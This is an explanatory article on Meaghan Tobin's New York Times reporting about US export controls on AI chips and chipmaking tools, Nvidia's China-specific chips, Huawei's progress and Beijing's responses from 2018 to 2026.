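# Meaghan Tobin's reporting on US chip export controls and China's access to Nvidia hardware

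## Who is Meaghan Tobin, and what are the chip rules she reports on?

Meaghan Tobin covers business and technology in Asia for The New York Times from Taipei. She regularly reports on export controls, which are government rules that ban or require a licence for selling listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The American controls she covers mainly concern AI chips and chipmaking tools. AI chips are the processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centres use to train and run AI models. The best known come from the Californian company Nvidia. Chipmaking tools are the machines that print, etch and inspect chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for both.

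Tobin has a degree in food studies and public health from New York University and once worked as a pastry chef. She spent 2014–15 in Taipei as a Luce Scholar, with a placement at a food safety centre, according to the Luce Foundation's profile, *Meaghan Tobin*. She then earned a master's degree in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School at Tufts University and studied Mandarin in Beijing for a year. According to Roush (2022), in *Washington Post hires Tobin to cover China tech and business*, she started in journalism in 2018 at the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong, then covered Chinese technology for Rest of World. The Washington Post hired her in December 2022 and based her in Taiwan, at least at first, while it tried to persuade Beijing to grant its correspondents visas. She later joined the Times, where she is Asia technology correspondent, according to *Meaghan Tobin*, her entry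 in Prowly's database of journalists. She is not Liza Tobin, a former White House China director whom reporters often quote on chip policy.

### Her articles on chips

The descriptions below are based on listings, citations and summaries of Tobin's articles, not the articles themselves, and the list is probably incomplete. The titles of the last two entries are an aggregator's summary lines, not the newspaper's headlines.

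- May 2025: "Nvidia's Chief Says U.S. Chip Controls on China Have Backfired". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. He was speaking at a news conference in Taiwan, according to Macao News' *Nvidia's boss says US chip controls have made Chinese tech stronger* (2025), a summary of the Times's report.
- June 2025: "How Washington Has Tried to Control China's Tech", an explainer on export controls under three presidential administrations.
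- Summer 2025: "China Is Spending Billions to Become an A.I. Superpower", on Beijing's use of industrial policy to help its AI companies catch up with American ones.
- Summer 2025: a report from an industry gathering in Shanghai, where Chinese companies showed their progress in AI and insiders told the Times that more Nvidia chips would speed it up.
- September 2025: "Nvidia Broke Antitrust Law, China Says, as Tensions With U.S. Mount", on a finding by Chinese regulators about one of Nvidia's acquisitions, which they announced on a day of trade talks.
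- December 2025: Tobin, in *Some Biden-era officials say access to Nvidia chips could help China's AI*, wrote about President Trump's decision to let Nvidia export some chips, and the concern that imports would buy Chinese AI companies time while China's own chipmakers improved.
- February 2026: Tobin (2026), in *despite investing $150B+ in 10+ years, China is expected to produce*, analysed how far Chinese chipmakers still trailed foreign ones in volume and performance.

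### From named companies to whole classes of goods

Tobin's June 2025 explainer came out while American and Chinese officials were meeting in London to settle their trade differences. In the Bangkok Post version, *How US has tried to control China's tech*, Tobin (2025) wrote that Washington has used export controls for years to slow China's development of advanced technologies, especially those with military uses. She quoted Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who said the Chinese side had wanted to discuss the controls in every meeting he attended over eight years of negotiations. Her account covers Trump's first administration, Biden's and Trump's second, and the method of control changed sharply between the first two.

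Trump's first administration targeted individual companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine. In October 2018 BIS put Fujian Jinhua, a maker of memory chips, on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that can receive US goods only under licence. It added Huawei, the largest Chinese telecoms company, and dozens of Huawei's affiliates in 2019 (Jones, 2025, *DeepSeek, Huawei, and how the US has struggled to limit Chinese tech*).

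Listing Huawei left a large gap, because chips made abroad were not American exports. Huawei designed its own chips and paid foreign factories, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. In 2020 BIS extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools or software, which covered practically every advanced factory in the world. Huawei's remaining option was SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker. That September the Commerce Department told SMIC's suppliers to apply for individual licences, citing a risk of military use, according to ITPro's *Huawei chip supplier SMIC hit by US restrictions*. SMIC denied any tie to the Chinese military, but BIS added it to the Entity List in December.

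The measures badly damaged Huawei's phone business but did little to limit China's overall access to computing power, since any Chinese company not on the list could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration closed that route with rules that applied to all of China. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* reproduces a passage in which BIS justified the rules by citing the use of advanced computing in surveillance and in the design of weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. The rules covered both high-performance chips and the tools for making them. *Balancing the Ledger*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as following the Huawei ban and preceding a substantial tightening on 17 October 2023.

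### How a performance limit works

BIS used a numerical score to define "advanced" chips. It multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip was working on. This makes speeds at different precisions comparable, because a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800.

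In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it also met a second condition, the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included this speed because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave them idle. Since a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by bringing either number below its threshold.

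Nvidia lowered the link speed. Within about a month it had a China version of the A100, the A800, with the same computing speed and links of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to the newer H100 to produce the H800, and both China versions were legal. The table shows the arithmetic, using Nvidia's specifications for the versions that go into large servers.

| Chip | Score (speed × bits) | Link speed, GB/s | Licence for China under the 2022 limit? | Under the 2023 limit? |
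|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Most analysts think the slower links did little to hold back Chinese buyers. The H800 matched the performance of the H100, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s. RAND blamed delay, because the Commerce Department saw its mistake a month after the 2022 rules but took until October 2023 to correct it. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticized the design of the rules. It argued that BIS had treated link speed as a chokepoint when sellers could understate it or ship chips whose speed the buyer could change afterwards, and had underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips.

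The October 2023 rules dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. BIS also added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop anyone getting round the limit by packaging many small, efficient chips together. Chips with middling scores now needed permission too if they were dense enough.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the rules covered a chip of its density. The H100's score is about 6.7 times as high, which matches the gap in computing performance that RAND gives. That gap was a real handicap for training. But in inference, which means running a finished model, the chip has to read much of the model out of memory to produce each new piece of text, and how fast it reads often matters more than how fast it calculates. The 2023 limit did not count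 memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the original H100 had. That is why the H20, though slower than the H100 at training a model, was faster at running one (Fortune, 2025).

Twice in two years, BIS chose which aspects of chip performance to measure, and Nvidia built a chip that was strong in the ones BIS had left out. The limits still had an effect, since the H20 was a much weaker training chip than the H800 it replaced. But it is hard to judge how useful a compliant chip is without knowing what it will be used for.

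### Why tools and memory have rules of their own

Chip limits restrict what China can buy. If they stood alone, Chinese companies could import the machinery and make their own substitutes. The tool controls restrict what China can make, and the October 2022 package drew their line by type of factory. A supplier needed a licence to equip a Chinese plant that made logic chips, the kind that compute, of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better. Similar lines applied to advanced memory plants. (The nanometre figure is a trade name for a generation of manufacturing; smaller means more transistors in the same space.)

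American companies do not make all of these machines. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern, and Japanese firms are strong in several other steps, so a purely American ban would have shifted sales to these foreign suppliers. By early 2023 Washington had reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict tools for logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, according to *Running on Ice*, a report by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy. Rhodium Group thought the combined restrictions could severely curb China's advanced chipmaking if governments enforced them rigorously.

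The controls faced a first test within months, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in the late summer of 2023. The phone had a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well beyond the limit the controls had set. CSIS noted at the time that the phone marked Huawei's return to 5G after years of US restrictions on its access to chips, design software and chipmaking equipment. Fortune (2024) reported that American chipmaking equipment had helped produce the processor. Commerce Department officials said they had seen no evidence that SMIC could make such chips at scale.

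Both points can be true, because tool controls work slowly. A ban on finished chips stops the next shipment, but a ban on chipmaking machines leaves existing ones running and takes effect as a company tries to expand, replace worn equipment or move to a finer generation. SMIC could reach 7 nanometres with older lithography machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, but every extra pass takes time and spoils some chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* therefore separates two verdicts that people tend to combine. DeepSeek's success led some observers to dismiss the idea that limiting chips could secure a lasting American lead. Others replied that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, and that the tool controls needed more time before anyone could judge them.

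On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories, and extended its controls to more tools. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time, making memory the third target of the controls. HBM is a stack of memory chips mounted right beside the processor so that data can move between them very quickly. Advanced AI chips need it, whoever designs the processor. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the new rule covered sales to any customer in China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Suppliers could still apply for a licence, but BIS would apply a presumption of denial.

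The memory rule covers a part of the supply chain that the other two don't. Even if SMIC produced enough good processors, Huawei would still have to put HBM next to them, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated that market. Huawei was buying from them, most notably from Samsung, according to CSIS. The chip rules gave Huawei two years' warning that memory might be restricted next, and time to build up stocks.

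### The diffusion rule and the change of government

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued his last big measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It applied beyond China, sorting the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could obtain AI chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that met security conditions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from receiving the chips. The rule also imposed the first export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed AI models.

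The caps were meant partly to stop diversion, in which a chip goes to a buyer or country other than the one its seller declared, and partly to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. But they also subjected dozens of friendly countries to a licensing system. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, an essay critical of the controls in general, called the rule "particularly onerous". Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it.

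The older controls on China remained, and for a while it seemed reasonable to expect more. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a history of Western export controls published in September 2025, drew on Tobin's explainer when it noted early indications that the second Trump administration was keeping and expanding the controls.

By then the administration had already halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* describes. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, and in January 2026 BIS made the H200's performance the new ceiling for case-by-case licences, according to IFP (2026), a think tank. But in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping its US-approved AI chips to China, and its chief executive did not explain why, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune,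 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

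## Have the controls backfired, as Nvidia's chief executive says?

Tobin reported opposite answers in May and December 2025. Huang said the controls had spurred Chinese companies on, while some Biden-era officials worried that Nvidia's chips would give Chinese AI companies more time.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different companies. Huang was talking mainly about chipmakers such as Huawei, which gain customers when a foreign competitor has to leave, while the officials were talking about the companies that train and run AI models, which lose a supplier. By late 2026 Huawei was shipping far more AI chips than when Huang spoke, though nobody has shown how much of that growth the controls caused. Its chips were still much weaker than Nvidia's best.

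### Washington's reversals on the H20 and H200

In early 2025, industry insiders expected the new Trump administration to restrict the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. The White House dropped the plan after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025).

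The reprieve lasted only days. Fortune (2025) reported that later in April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and that the company announced a $5.5 billion write-down. The sum was large because the H20 had hardly any other market, since customers elsewhere could buy better chips.

In July the Commerce Department changed course on the H20. Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, according to S&P Global, and members of Congress asked Trump to reconsider. Earlier that month Washington had also lifted its licence requirement for chip-design software. Under terms the administration set in August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would hand over 15% of what they earned from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. The Wire China (2025) called the payment "gratuity-like" and said export controls had become bargaining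 chips in trade talks.

A much bigger change came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% cut. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that other American chipmakers could apply on the same terms. *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that officials had considered options ranging from a complete ban to unlimited exports that would flood the Chinese market and overwhelm Huawei.

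BIS set out the conditions in a rule issued on 13 January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. The seller must certify that American customers can get enough of them, and it may not ship China more than half the volume it sells in the United States. Buyers must show that they have adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes.

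The testing requirement also avoided a legal problem. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but customs can charge a 25% import tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the country for testing.

None of these payments changes what a chip can do in a Chinese data centre, so the deals make sense as security policy only if the sales would be safe, or useful to the United States, even without the payments.

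### The case for selling

Huang's argument depends on where Chinese companies spend the money they can't spend at Nvidia. Much of it goes to Huawei, which can use it to design its next chip. The customers' engineers also find faults in Huawei's chips and write software for them, which makes the chips easier to use.

Software matters because most AI developers work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large system to another platform is slow and expensive. A developer who can't get Nvidia's chips has to switch anyway, and afterwards has less reason to return to Nvidia.

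Macao News (2025), summarising the Times's report, writes that Huang also worried Huawei would become a tough competitor outside China. By September 2026 Huawei was exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

The administration adopted much of this reasoning. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it hoped the H200 decision would let Nvidia draw demand away from Chinese chipmakers, depriving them of the revenue and customer feedback they need to improve. Trump also concluded, according to Bloomberg Government's source, that the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance.

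These two reasons are in tension. If Huawei's systems are comparable, the H200 gives China little that it lacks, but Chinese companies also have little reason to switch to it. The H200 can draw customers away from Huawei only if it offers them something Huawei doesn't.

The plan also needed Beijing's cooperation, because Beijing could discourage imports to protect Huawei. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and a supporter of the H200 decision, raised this problem within days. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), he said, "They're rejecting our chips," and was no longer certain that the approach would work.

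### The case for withholding

Supporters of the controls believe that China has capable engineers and plenty of electricity but too little computing power. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 to China, Liza Tobin, the former White House China director, told The Wire China that the decision had given China the key to its "biggest constraint in the AI race".

The H200 would loosen that constraint much further. Its BIS score is the same as the H100's, about 6.7 times the H20's. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. Former US security officials thought that many chips would roughly equal the computing power of a typical leading American AI company. Matching their processing speed alone would take more than 13 million H20s.

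That ratio applies to training more than to inference. The H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second and the H20 at 4.0, so the H200 is only about a fifth faster when memory speed is the limiting factor. The H200 decision therefore most helped companies that wanted to train large models, and training is the use that most worries supporters of the controls.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The New York Times that the decision was "nuts", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) cites warnings from China hawks in Washington that such chips could speed up the development of Beijing's military capabilities. Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, saw the approval as part of a softer line towards America's main geopolitical rival.

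Much of the disagreement is about whether imported Nvidia chips replace Huawei chips or add to them. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks buyers, each H200 may take a sale from it, and Huang has a point. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, each H200 adds to China's total supply. Invezz argues that this second case applies, because Chinese companies buy both kinds of chip at once and official purchasing rules guarantee demand for the domestic ones.

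Huang's argument therefore depends on how well the controls on chipmaking tools work. Without an effective ban on tools, a ban on chips would be much closer to the gift he describes.

### What the fall in Nvidia's share shows

Huang's main evidence in May 2025 was the fall in Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market. He said it had dropped from nearly 95% at the start of Biden's presidency to 50%, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025).

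But a ban by itself lowers the seller's market share. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 of every 100 chips and Chinese companies sell the other five. If a ban cuts Nvidia's sales to five, its share drops to 50%, even if the Chinese companies don't sell more chips or make better ones.

The outcome was less extreme. According to Nvidia's annual reports, its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from about $3.9 billion in the financial year that ended as Biden took office to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. Those figures cover all its products, not just AI chips. Still, they suggest that Nvidia was losing share in a very fast-growing market where its Chinese competitors were also growing.

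Chinese chipmakers have grown under the controls, but not necessarily because of them. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China's drive to build its own supply chain began long before the United States restricted AI chips. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first of those rules. The controls may well have added urgency, and they certainly gave Chinese companies a reason to try domestic chips. Judging how much difference they made requires looking past market share to what Huawei can produce, how good its chips are, and whether customers choose them when they are free to buy from Nvidia.

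### Huawei's output and performance in 2026

Huang's case has become stronger on output since he made it. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports these figures from the market research firm IDC. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows also shipped more.

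Even here, part of the fall in Nvidia's share, to 34%, reflects a drop in its own shipments. The figures imply that it shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. If it had shipped that many again, and every other company's shipments had stayed the same, its share would have been about 48%. It would probably have been higher, since some of Huawei's customers would have bought from Nvidia.

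Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian account of the announcement. Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. By IDC's count, Nvidia was still about 100,000 chips ahead at the end of June, though Xu may have been counting later months.

Huawei's output also includes parts made outside China. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon inside its chips, from TSMC through intermediaries despite the controls. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign memory. While these stocks last, it can ship more chips than China can make.

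Huang's argument is weaker on performance. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that Huawei's 910C delivers an estimated 60–70% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The 910C is about a seventh as fast as the B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, on 4-bit numbers, a compact format that suits inference. Hart writes for a small news site and the estimates are rough, but better-known outlets describe the same gap. The Straits Times reports that Huawei still trails Nvidia's top chips and that its next model, the Ascend 960, won't go on sale until 2027. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips have taken more than half the domestic market, but Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

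Trump probably concluded that Huawei's systems were comparable by looking at whole machines rather than individual chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend chips into one machine, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei machine can calculate faster overall, but it needs more than five times as many chips and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, nearly four times the power. China can spare the electricity more easily than the chips, and comparing one machine with another doesn't show how many Huawei can build.

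If the 910C were typical of the 572,000 chips Huawei shipped, they would do roughly as much inference as 340,000 to 400,000 H100s. The two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered would have provided at least five times that capacity. Deliveries on that scale might have taken customers from Huawei, as the administration hoped, but they would also have given China's AI companies far more computing power than Huawei could supply, as the Biden-era officials feared.

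Those orders are also the best available evidence of what customers want. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing Beijing for access to the H200 soon after Trump's announcement, which suggests they were not content with Huawei's chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes domestic suppliers gaining ground as Beijing pushes for self-reliance, so their sales reflect official pressure as well as merit. Huawei's growth is real, but most of the evidence that Chinese buyers prefer its chips comes from a market in which both governments restrict what they can buy.

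### Nvidia's lobbying and the bills in Congress

Nvidia has a large financial interest in the argument that the controls have backfired, and it has spent heavily on lobbying lawmakers. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long sat on the board. Sources told CBS News that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the export licences.

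Nvidia itself spent less on lobbying. According to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying spending, the company's in-house total for 2025 was $3.46 million, including $1.9 million in the third quarter.

Nvidia won its main lobbying fight of 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Lawmakers kept it out of the annual defence bill, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on 3 December. Trump approved H200 sales to China on 8 December.

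Supporters of tighter controls tried again in 2026, using the next defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure that gets into the final text is very likely to become law. In July Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Supporters also pushed for two related measures, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains. By September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

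*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes two bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. It would not ban the H200, but Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips.

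The MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools, including those made by ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for US permission. If China is held back by how many chips Huawei can make, this bill matters more to the backfire question than the other two, because it addresses Huawei's chip supply rather than the competition it faces.

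In November, news outlets reported that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News. Lawmakers and advocates said the reports had made the chip measures more likely to pass, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker who had to agree to the measures, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. As of 4 December Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

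Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a hearing at which senators of both parties questioned Huang. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accusing him of raising profits by putting national security at risk and asking why the government had let him. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the committee had authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, the official responsible for the licences, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

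## How did Chinese companies and Beijing respond?

Tobin's reports from China in 2025 show that Chinese technology companies wanted Nvidia's chips, which were better than domestic ones and which their engineers already knew how to program. The government wanted them to buy Chinese chips instead, so that Washington could no longer cut off the supply. Until the summer of 2025, American rules were the main limit on what the companies could buy. After that, Beijing was often stricter than Washington, and it let in only a small share of the H200s that Washington approved.

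A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to accept slower training and spend engineers' time on the move, while the whole country benefits from a stronger domestic industry. Without government pressure, most companies would therefore switch less than Beijing wanted. They did have some reason of their own to switch, since each American reversal made Nvidia a less reliable supplier.

### Spending and stockpiling before the H20 ban

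In April 2025 Tobin covered the AI spending of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance had spent an estimated $11 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year, more than any American company except Microsoft, though the Chinese orders included the weakened H20. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $23 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

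Some of the demand came from fear of a ban. Chinese companies reportedly asked Nvidia for about one million H20 chips before Washington restricted them in April 2025. That order would have matched about 150,000 H100s in processing speed, but would have been equivalent to far more H100s for inference.

Nvidia could fill only part of the request. It reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to late April 2025, and another $2.5 billion of orders that it could not ship once the licence requirement took effect. The stockpiles still reduced the ban's impact, because companies could run their models on chips they already had while they tested Chinese ones.

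Tobin also reported that month that China had exempted advanced chips from its tariffs on American goods, which Beijing had raised to 125% in its trade war with Washington. The exemption suggests that the government was unwilling to make Chinese industry pay those tariffs on parts it could not yet replace.

It mattered less to Nvidia than to companies with factories in the United States, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. Two weeks earlier, China's semiconductor industry association had told importers that a chip's origin for customs purposes was the place where its wafer was made. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so the tariffs on American goods already did not apply to most of them.

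### State money for chips and AI

Tobin's report on state funding for AI followed in July 2025. For chips, the industrial policy it described works on both supply and demand.

China's national chip investment fund raised a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, roughly as much as its first two rounds combined. It invests in chip factories and the companies that equip them.

Beijing also steers customers to Chinese chipmakers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. Some local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times. This helped offset the cost of the extra power that Chinese chips need for the same work.

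The state's role has grown since Tobin's report. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. By then DeepSeek was partly state-owned, and central and local governments were seeking shares in AI start-ups. Companies that planned to expand abroad often resisted, because state ownership can put off foreign customers and regulators. The government was also helping to decide how SMIC would divide its scarce advanced production capacity among Huawei and other chip designers.

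### The 2025 Shanghai conference and the turn against the H20

Tobin's other July 2025 report came from that year's Shanghai conference. Industry insiders told the Times that more Nvidia chips would help Chinese companies improve faster. Washington had agreed less than two weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, so it was reasonable to expect large orders.

Beijing obstructed Nvidia's sales in China. On 31 July, days after the conference, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including "backdoors" that might let outsiders control or disable it. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, officials advised companies against buying the H20, especially for government work. In September, the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

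Officials had given similar advice in 2024, but companies had mostly kept buying. This time, Nvidia's H20 sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, around 1% of their level in the quarter before the ban. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said large orders had not come in because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Tobin's sources were right about what the companies wanted, but this did not reliably predict what they would buy. Beijing could refuse the H20 and tolerate the loss because the chip was used mainly for inference. Unlike training, inference can be split among many small groups of chips, so companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei's 910C also calculates several times faster than the H20, although its memory is slower.

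Companies moved part of this work to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier, though it started from a very low base.

### The antitrust finding against Nvidia

On 15 September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law, and Tobin reported the finding the same day. The case concerned Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of the networking equipment that links chips in a data centre. The regulator had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms.

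American export controls later made it illegal for Nvidia to sell many of its best products to Chinese customers. The Chinese regulator did not explain in its statement what Nvidia had done wrong. If the complaint was about supply, Nvidia could not have satisfied both governments.

Tobin's report linked the finding to the trade talks under way that day, and later events support the link. The regulator had opened its investigation in December 2024, a week after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in October 2025, the White House said China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. That suggests Beijing valued the case at least partly as something to trade away, and that protecting Huawei wasn't the only reason for its treatment of Nvidia.

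### How many H200s reached China?

By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that very few Nvidia H200 chips had yet gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). BIS does not seem to have been stalling, since Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

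That summer Beijing began to let some chips in. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies they might be allowed to buy limited numbers for training. The total approved could be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

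This policy was more precise than Beijing's earlier policy on the H20. It rationed Nvidia chips for work that Chinese chips did badly and reserved the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Each delivery was nearly five times the size of the cluster of 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024. But developers were training much larger models by 2026, and 10,000 chips was a small fraction of what Washington had allowed either company to buy.

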